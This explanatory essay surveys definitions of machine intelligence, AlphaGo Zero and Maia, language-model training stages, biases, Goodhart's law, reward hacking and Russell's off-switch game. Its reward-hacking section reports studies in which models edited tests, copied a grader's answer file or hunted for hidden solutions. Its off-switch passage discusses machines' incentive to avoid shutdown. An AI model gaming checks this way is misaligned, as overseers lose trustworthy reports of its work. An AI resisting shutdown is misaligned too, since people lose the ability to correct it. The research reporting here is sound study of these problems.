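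Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible wherever a general agent can. This condition excludes traps, because no agent can be sure of doing well if it must choose between two unmarked doors and one locks it in forever without reward. The proof applies to agents whose hypotheses all come from a set of environments in which some single agent can eventually do well everywhere. But AIXI's hypotheses include environments with traps, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much this matters by constructing a reference machine that puts a huge weight on the hypothesis that any departure from a certain habit ends all reward forever. If the habit is guessing one head, AIXI would keep guessing one head even with biased coins, for half the reward it could have had, because testing the hypothesis looks too dangerous. So the choice of reference machine, a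 seemingly technical part of the definition of K, can determine whether the "optimal" agent does anything sensible.

No computer could run AIXI, because it requires K(μ), which no program can compute. Even if K(μ) were known, comparing every plan in every environment would be infeasible. The top learner in Legg and Veness's experiment was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation that uses a much smaller set of hypotheses and samples possible futures instead of considering them all.

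### An agent inside its world

AIXI would have another problem even on an infinitely fast computer. All of its hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can contain AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world or correctly predict another agent like itself. Real machines are part of the world, and a robot that treats its own decision-making as something outside the world has no sound way to predict what will happen if it drops a weight on its own computer.

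Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the theory to agents inside their worlds. Each agent forms hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. If two such agents meet, each has to predict an agent that is predicting it, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues show that the predictions can still be consistent. Their result relies on an idealised device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, so their agent is also a theoretical ideal.

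Embedded agents can behave differently from conventional ones. Suppose two copies of the same agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. A conventional agent defects, because defecting earns it $2 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if the other defects. An embedded agent knows that its copy reasons the same way, so it treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. It expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

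Meulemans and colleagues consider this the rational choice, but many philosophers and economists object that the agent should defect because its choice cannot cause its copy to do anything. Both sides want the agent to maximise expected utility, but they interpret P(s | a, e) differently. Meulemans and colleagues read it as the probability of outcome s given the news that the agent does a, while their critics read it as the probability that doing a would cause s. In most problems, including the doctor's, the two readings give the same answer. But the standard that Russell and Norvig value for its exactness is incomplete until a builder picks one of them, and the choice will matter more as copies of the same AI system begin to deal with each other.

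### AIXI as an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI, which nobody expects to build, as the top of a scale of machine capability. Lower down they place systems about as capable as a typical person, and above those, systems that outperform large groups of human experts. Better and better machines could approach AIXI but never reach it. They point out that most forecasts extrapolate from today's systems, which might differ greatly from later ones, whereas a limit holds for any system. It shows, for instance, that a machine can learn only so much from a given amount of data.

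Genewein and colleagues also use the theory to ask how far current methods might go. Training a large language model to predict text resembles the predicting half of AIXI, since good prediction requires finding compact patterns in the data. The other half is planning, which developers now add through reinforcement learning and software that lets a model search and plan. Genewein and colleagues conclude that there may be no fundamental theoretical obstacle to building superhuman systems this way. They describe the argument as incomplete and inconclusive, and note that today's models still struggle to keep learning after training.

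The scale is better for illustrating intelligence than for measuring it. Nobody can compute the score of AIXI or any other system, so we can't tell how far a system is from the top. It is also unclear where people belong on the scale. Legg and Hutter, who both co-wrote the 2026 paper, suggested in 2007 that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Genewein and colleagues respond to such concerns by saying that they do not use the score literally. The score could count only the tasks that people care about, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that establish AIXI as a limit.

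### Do limited resources belong in the definition?

AIXI can be the most intelligent agent only because Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, sets no limits on an agent's time and memory. Stuart Russell includes these limits in his standard, bounded optimality, under which the ideal is the program that performs best on a given machine. Wang goes furthest and makes coping with such limits the essence of intelligence. These definitions give very different results for Stockfish and AIXI.

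| | Stockfish | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Scores very low, because it only plays chess | Has the highest possible score |
| Russell | Close to ideal for chess, if few programs would play better on the same computer | Not a candidate, because no machine can run it |
| Wang | Closer to instinct than intelligence, because its ability stays the same however many games it plays | Not intelligent, because it never runs short of time or memory |

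Legg and Hutter argue that mentioning resources in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition need not repeat the fact. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation. Asked about Block's enormous table of stored replies, they answer that an agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and that they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table.

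The argument is sound for measuring existing machines. If a robot has to act within a second, that limit already affects its actions and therefore its score. The argument is weaker as guidance for builders. In the formal model the environment waits for the agent's next action, so an agent could think for a billion years between moves without lowering its score. A builder who aims for the highest Υ is aiming at AIXI, which has no method for deciding what to think about or when to stop.

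Russell's standard defines the ideal program for a machine M and a set of environments E as the one that maximises V(p, M, E), where p ranges over the programs M can run and V is the expected utility of running p on M in E. Suppose a hospital has two programs for handling emergencies. The exact program takes 10 minutes to decide and the rule of thumb takes 1 minute. Each minute of delay does the patient 2 points of harm. Apart from delay, the exact program's decisions do 5 points of harm on average and the rule of thumb's do 9. The total is 25 points for the exact program and 11 for the rule of thumb, so the hospital should run the rule of thumb. On a computer twenty times as fast, the totals fall to 6 and 9.1, so the exact program is better. A builder who compared only the quality of the decisions would choose the exact program on both computers.

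The main objection is that finding the best program for a machine can be harder than solving the original problem, and the answer may change with every new processor. Russell replies that builders can do this work in advance, so the agent need not do it when it has to act. He and Devika Subramanian also proposed a looser standard in 1995. A program meets it if it would match the best one when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, which makes the standard less sensitive to small differences in hardware.

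Wang thinks Russell's standard still doesn't go far enough, because a system with limited resources can have enough for all its tasks if it accepts only those it can handle. He requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time, and to be open to tasks and information its designers did not foresee. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, each under some time pressure. Such a system usually has no known procedure for what it faces, or no time to carry one out, so it has to put together a solution using its past experience and whatever time it has. Wang contrasts this with "computation", in which a fixed procedure turns each input into an output. NARS, the reasoning system he has built on this principle, divides its time among competing tasks according to priorities that shift with experience, so the same question can lead to different answers at different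 times.

In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang replies to Legg and Hutter. He argues that systems with limited resources differ in kind from systems with unlimited resources, and that a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. In chess, for example, a player with five minutes needs a sense of which moves deserve attention, and nobody would discover how to build that sense by studying a player with unlimited time, who needs only to follow every line to the end. Wang also notes that intelligence tests have time limits, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does.

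He also objects, mistakenly, that AIXI's actions can change only its rewards and not its environment. In Legg and Hutter's model, the laws of the environment are fixed, but what happens next can depend on everything the agent has done. One of their examples is a playground slide, where the agent gets a large reward for sliding down only if it has given up a small reward to climb.

The best reply to Wang is that his definition does not require adaptations to succeed. He counts a change in behaviour as adaptive if the system's past experience supports it, even if it makes matters worse. This is reasonable for a single decision, and it is also how Legg and Hutter judge the player who says yes to the thirteenth note. But they then average over many environments, so an agent whose adaptations regularly fail gets a low score. Wang's definition has no such check. Replying to him in *Defining Artificial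 Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) argue that success at tasks should play a larger part in the definition. Wang answers that a machine can succeed at any fixed set of tasks because its designers solved them beforehand, in which case the intelligence was theirs. That is a good reason to test machines on unfamiliar tasks, but a tester would still have to count how many of them the machine gets right.

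## When do human-like behaviour and effective behaviour come apart?

One machine can make more good moves than another but fewer human-like ones. Google's AI company DeepMind produced a clear example in 2017 with Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave two neural networks the same design. They trained one on records of human games and let the other, AlphaGo Zero, learn only by playing against itself.

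### One network design, two targets

Each network takes in a position and gives a probability pₐ for every possible move a, along with a forecast v of the result. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, training reduces the error

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and πₐ is the target probability for move a.

The important difference is where π comes from. For the human-trained network, π is 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move, while AlphaGo Zero gets π from a search. The program explores 1,600 lines of play before each move, and πₐ is roughly the share of them that begin with a. Suppose the network alone gives one move 50% and another 30%, but the lines after the second move turn out better, so 1,200 of the 1,600 lines begin with it. Training then raises that move's probability from 30% towards 75%.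 The improved network guides the next search to better lines, which gives the network a better target.

| | Trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in forecasting the results of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, according to the paper's table of errors, although the main text gives the opposite result. This comparison favours AlphaGo Zero, because Silver and colleagues gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight when they trained the other network on human games.

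The difference of five percentage points seems small next to the difference in strength. AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals on about half their moves without having seen a human game, presumably because professionals often find the best move. Human-like and effective play overlap a good deal when the people are experts, and a fairly small share of moves can decide who wins. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people, mastering ladders (long forced sequences that end in a capture) only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

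DeepMind had already built several versions of AlphaGo that first learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time.

| Program | Learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
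| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |

The three-day AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and won them all. The larger version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 wins their ratings predict. The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes were worth about 600 Elo points each, so the match between the two networks of identical design is a fairer test.

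### Predicting chess players

Maia's developers chose to judge their chess program by how closely it matches human play. Their measure was move-matching, the share of positions in which the program picks the move the person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor of the same name, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3. Leela, in the table, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

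| Program | Built to | Match rate in Tang and colleagues' test | Match rate in Monroe and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Win | 40.4% | – |
| Leela | Win | 44.0% | – |
| Maia | Predict people | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Predict people | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Maia-3 | Predict people | – | 57.1% |

No program could predict amateurs' moves with close to 100% accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), a study of predicting individual players, points out that the same amateur does not always make the same move in the same position.

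A chess engine that looks less far ahead doesn't reproduce the particular kinds of mistake that weak players make. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, every version matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost any level. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was best at predicting players close to the level it had trained on. Adding search, which finds replies that human players overlook, lowered Maia's match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search is a large part of what makes AlphaGo Zero strong.

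Monroe and colleagues used one network design both to predict human chess moves and to play well. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3. Trained on games that an engine had played against itself, it raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points and helped Leela finish ahead of Stockfish in three tournaments. They conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". This holds for the design, but they trained a separate network for each goal, and neither is both the best predictor and the best player.

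Someone who wants to win, or to check whether a move was sound, needs Stockfish or Leela. Maia is more useful as a practice opponent of a chosen strength, or for showing players where others at their level tend to make mistakes. Tang and colleagues argue that engines teach poorly because a learner can see how a near-perfect player would have improved on a move but not how to reach that level. A teaching program needs to show a realistic progression from one level to the next. The original Maia rarely did, because its nine versions learned separately. In only 1% of positions did it give the correct move a steadily higher probability as the rating rose, compared with 27% for Maia-2. But Maia cannot identify the correct move, so a tutor would need an engine as well.

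In Monroe and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, matched 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia-2 did. GPT-3.5 had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves, which Maia-2 ignores. Even so, the result fits the fact that language models, too, are first trained to predict what people do.

### The stages of training a language model

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and the stages apply different standards.

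| Stage | What training rewards | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Giving a high probability to the next piece of human text | What people write |
| Preference training | Producing answers that raters prefer | What people approve of |
| Training on checkable tasks | Getting the right final answer | What is correct |

In pretraining, the error for each piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the writer wrote. This is the same quantity as the move term for the human-trained Go network. If most writers make the same mistake in a certain context, the model gets its lowest error by predicting the mistake.

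The next stage usually begins with more imitation, this time of good example answers. Developers then show raters pairs of answers and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The same type of formula turns a difference in Elo ratings into a chance of winning. If A leads by 1 point, a rater should prefer it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

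The formula assumes that raters are more consistent than people often are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it forces preferences to be transitive, so it cannot fit a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), RLHF also treats what raters choose as what they want, so a model can learn their errors of judgement. Approval also differs from resemblance to people, because people may prefer an answer that is more patient and better organised than anything they would write themselves.

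In the last stage of training, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, much as z in Go depends on who won. The resulting systems write out their working at length before they answer, so developers call them reasoning models.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, suggest that language models can seem irrational because people evaluate them by measures that differ from the models' training goals. If so, the stages of training a model has been through would matter a good deal. Two studies from 2026 compared models that had been through different stages.

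### Which stage makes a model less human?

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned model from the same developer, which had typically also been through preference training. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The study measured how closely each model's probabilities correlated with people's choices.

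The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. It still did better by about five to one when both models received identical prompts, so the format of the question doesn't explain the result. But aligned models were better at predicting single-round games, by about four to one, and choices between lotteries, by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to how people behave in each setting. Over many rounds, people retaliate, return favours and remember who misled them. In a single round they stay closer to the textbook solution, and so do the aligned models' predictions. This is consistent with alignment training models to produce what people approve of rather than predict what they do. But "aligned" covers several kinds of training, so the results don't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of example answers.

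The best evidence on the effect of training on checkable problems comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between gambles. The study started from three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, whether the odds were stated or past payoffs were listed, and whether the person or model had to explain the choice. It then compared the answers with those of an agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff.

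| | Correlation with the payoff maximiser |
|---|---|
| Leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 | Below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

Neither kind of model behaved much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest among the leading models, but its correlation with people was only 0.42. Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open model. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained in mathematical reasoning behaved far more like the payoff maximiser than the ordinary version did, and Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that this training is a key cause of the difference. That is plausible, but they didn't do the training themselves, so they couldn't hold everything else fixed.

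People's low correlation with the maximiser does not prove they were irrational. Someone who takes $60 for certain over a 70% chance of $100 gives up $10 on average, but may reasonably value each dollar of the first $60 more than each dollar of the next $40. Ge and colleagues had also picked gambles where people were likely to choose differently from the maximiser.

The effect of order is better evidence of irrationality, since no set of utilities can justify changing a choice because two options have swapped places. Conversational models often changed their choices for this reason, while reasoning models almost never did. The conversational models were irrational in ways that most people are not, since people were much closer to the reasoning models on order and were less affected than conversational models by whether the amounts were gains or losses.

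### Human biases

Psychologists have documented many ways people's judgements depart from a rational standard. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. An experimenter can test a model for anchoring by asking what share of a budget it would allocate, then asking again after mentioning a figure such as 74%. The difference between the average answers with and without the figure measures the bias.

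Anchoring is the most consistent human-like bias in recent models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found it in all ten models tested, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was nearly nine times as large in the most affected model, MiniMax M2.5, as in the least affected, GLM-5. More capable models were not reliably less prone to it. Opus 5 was more prone than the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5, although Fable 5 was less prone than Haiku.

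The evidence on other biases is less clear. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for six biases and found that they showed anchoring as people do. Their framing effects, in which responses differ between a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, were the reverse of people's. All seven models also tended away from loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan because of what one has already spent), though these three results are tentative because each bias had only five test items. However, the agents with search tools, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did let past costs influence them. A model that overcorrects on a familiar psychology question may still make the same error during a longer task, so a single questionnaire is a poor guide to how it will behave at work.

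In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage of training the biases come from. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the sets of instructions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune them. They trained each model three times on its own set and three times on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared fine-tuning data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data was not the main source of the biases.

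Fine-tuning still made a large difference to individual biases. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's tendency to judge valid arguments by whether their conclusions were believable rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Pretraining seems to determine which biases fine-tuning brings out. But the two models also differ in design, so the cause might not be the text they learned from. Both are small and old, and the experiment did not include training on tasks with checkable answers.

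### Consistent choices

The axioms behind expected utility offer a different test, because they require only that an agent's choices be consistent with each other. One of them is independence, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes as requiring that a preference between two gambles depend only on how they differ. Many people violate it. They prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of gambles is the first with every probability divided by four, so no set of utilities is consistent with both preferences.

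Language models do fairly well on the simpler axioms. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's leading models and Llama 3.1 (70B) scored a perfect 1.000 for transitivity, and the lowest score was 0.957, from Qwen 3 (8B). The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a separate condition that adding a third option should not change the preference between the first two. All but one of the open models also favoured whichever option was listed first, the same kind of error that Ge and colleagues found in conversational models.

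*Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a less favourable test of the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, which found widespread violations. The models complied much better when they reasoned more before answering. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by contrast, extra reasoning made no reliable difference to any of the six biases. The results may differ because a model can compare two gambles by arithmetic but has nothing to check an estimate against when an anchor has distorted it.

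Consistency is also weak evidence that the choices are good. *Revealed Rationality* cites another study in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms but sometimes pursued unappealing goals.

### Does imitation cap a system at human level?

Silver and colleagues gave a common argument for self-play, that human data may "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument precise. A perfect imitator of several players learns the average of their move probabilities, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can never exceed that of the best player. If three players have expected scores of 40, 50 and 60, the imitator's is 50.

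The argument fails if the imitator doesn't copy the probabilities faithfully. Developers can make a model favour its likelier answers by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, which makes the chance of each answer proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is its original probability. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A faithful imitator, with τ = 1, also plays the best move 40% of the time. With τ = 0.5 it does so 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), or about 73%, of the time, and this approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because their mistakes are split among six different moves.

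Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models only on games between chess players rated below a set limit. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its data. Picking the likeliest move works like a vote among the players, which helps only if they make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, a model that always picks the likeliest move will fall into it every time. A rating of 1500 is about average on Lichess, the website the games came from, so the experiment shows that an imitator can beat everyone it learned from, but not that it can beat the best humans.

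A model that imitates many people could outperform each of them by combining their knowledge. For example, suppose three specialists each know the best of ten options on a different third of the questions and guess on the rest. Each is right 40% of the time. On any question, the average of their answers gives the best option a probability of 40% and each of the others about 7%, so a model that learns this average and picks the most likely option is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works in a similar idealised case. Combining knowledge probably matters more for language models than for chess models, since no single person knows everything in a language model's training text.

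Further training can bring out ability that an imitator has but doesn't show. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Whatever level it was imitating, simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns that state into a move, to choose the best move. On positions not used in the retraining, accuracy at the lowest levels rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, which suggests that the network already contained most of the information needed. But Maia-2 could already find these moves when imitating stronger players, so the retraining recovered skill from the data without going beyond it.

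To play better than the people it learned from, a system needs a way to find good moves that people don't play and a signal for recognising them as good. AlphaGo Master had both. It began by imitating people, continued with search and self-play, and beat leading professionals 60–0, so starting with imitation did not limit it to human level. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human data, was stronger still, but Master also relied on hand-designed features, so human games may not be the reason it was weaker.

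Language models have followed a similar route. The Claude model behind a quantum attack on lattices published in November 2026 had first learned to predict human text, yet it found and proved a result that no human had. Proofs and the results of Go games can be checked, and reinforcement learning can exceed human performance on such tasks as long as the system can't earn the reward without doing the task. For advice or essays, the reward usually comes from raters' preferences. Raters can recognise some answers that are better than any they could write, but when they can't tell which of two answers is better, their choices don't train the model to give better ones.

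## What goes wrong when a machine maximises the objective it is given?

Training pushes a system towards whatever its builders reward, but people can rarely write down a reward that covers everything they want. Most of AI still follows what Russell and Norvig call the standard model, in which people supply a complete objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Economists and control engineers do much the same when they maximise a profit or minimise a cost. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig write that the standard model is probably not the right one in the long run.

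Their main example is a self-driving car. A builder might give it the objective of reaching the destination safely. Every trip carries some risk from other drivers, so a car that put safety above everything else would never leave the garage. The builder therefore has to specify how much risk to accept for a journey, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake. Passengers would want different trade-offs, and nobody has a complete list of the trade-offs to specify.

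The rules of chess define winning, but winning is a safe objective only while the program can do nothing except move pieces. Russell and Norvig point out that a machine able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or take over other computers to get more computing time. Both actions would raise its chance of winning, so neither would be a malfunction. In a laboratory, the builders could reset the machine and correct the objective. A system already in use may do damage before anyone corrects the objective, and a more capable system can do more damage.

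### When a measure becomes a target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a website that recommends content to show how an incomplete objective fails. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the example caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100, and more of one eventually means less of another. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers leave out both it and variety, so the machine maximises only revenue plus engagement.

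The table shows one path the machine could take, starting from a site with plenty of variety and well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine does what the designers hoped, and the score and the true value rise together. After the score reaches 10, it keeps rising while the true value falls. By 14 the true value has lost all its earlier gains, and it falls by 1.86 points over the last 0.14 points of score. A designer who watched only the score would see steady progress throughout.

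Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, everything left out of its objective ends up at its minimum. Under fairly general conditions, people can end up worse off by any amount if that minimum is low enough. The proof assumes that everything people value uses up some shared resource. If keeping variety used none of that resource, the machine would have no reason to reduce it. The paper also shows that designers can, in theory, avoid the loss by changing the objective at regular intervals. Here they could add variety to the score once it reached 10, but they would have to notice that variety had fallen.

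The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording of Goodhart's law in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Some measures remain more useful than others when they become targets. Suppose a company hires the top scorer among thousands of applicants, and each score is the person's ability plus an error. The top scorer is probably very able if exceptional ability is more common than huge errors, but probably has a badly wrong score if huge errors are more common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes theoretical results of this kind, in which further optimisation goes from useful to useless, and then to harmful, as extreme errors become more common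 relative to extreme true values.

The reward models that developers train on raters' preferences are measures too. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as training moved a language model further from its starting point, its true reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then levelled off or fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises it by about 40%, and developers with few comparisons should stop optimising early. In the paper's experiments a large model stood in for the human raters, so "true reward" meant that model's judgement. The formula fitted well even with random noise in the judgements, but people's errors may not resemble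 random noise.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Even when a program can check a task, a system can sometimes pass the test without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in coding tasks so that a program that followed the written specification could not pass. If a function should return 2 for some input, for example, the altered test might require 3. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass involved cheating. On realistic tasks with several files, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On single-function tasks with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote an object that counted as equal to anything the test compared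 it with.

Letting the model stop and flag the problem for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Instructions mattered most on the small tasks. When those had contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report any flawed test. The loosest instructions told the models both to follow the specification and to pass every test, which was impossible, so the instructions partly explain the high rates.

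In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, every task could be solved honestly. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching a 50-megabyte log for certain entries. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them. The share of runs in which a model took shortcuts like this ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Thaman then moved such files out of reach, protected the scoring code and checked each step. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But on harder versions of the tasks, every model took more shortcuts, including the two that had taken none.

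Closing a loophole doesn't stop models from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs. Gui had blocked internet access and deleted every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. They typically searched the project's history, then its raw storage, and then the rest of the computer. Gui believes they learned the habit in training environments that did contain the answers. This is plausible, but Gui did not train any models to test it. The count may also be too high because it includes looking up installed packages, which is sensible in at least one of the tasks, repairing a software package.

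These rates can't be combined into a general figure for how often models cheat. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different kinds of exploit, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to exploit their rewards became more misaligned on separate evaluations, while models that never learned to did not. Telling the model during training that the exploit was acceptable largely prevented this wider misalignment. The model still learned to hack, but it scored about the same on the other evaluations as one that had never hacked. One explanation is that a model that exploits a reward with permission doesn't learn a general disregard for what people want.

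### A machine that is unsure what people want

Better tests make a fixed objective harder to exploit, but they still leave it incomplete. Russell proposes replacing the fixed objective with a single aim, to satisfy human preferences. The machine would be uncertain at first what those preferences are and would learn about them from what people do. He and his colleagues call this problem an assistance game. Its two players are a person who knows what they want and a machine that tries to achieve it without being told exactly what it is.

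Suppose a self-driving car starts by assigning a 50% probability that its passenger cares most about comfort and 50% that they care most about speed. A passenger who prefers comfort would ask it to slow down on 80% of rough roads, and one who prefers speed would ask on 10%. If the passenger asks on a rough road, Bayes' rule raises the probability of comfort from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), about 89%. The car can then drive more gently for the rest of the journey without another request.

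In preference training, the machine also learns from people, but developers usually then freeze the reward model, so the machine again maximises a fixed objective, as in the standard model. In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning what people want while it works, so it has a reason to ask before doing something that might be a mistake.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the game, the machine can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

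Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The machine has only these probabilities, while the person knows the actual value.

| Choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

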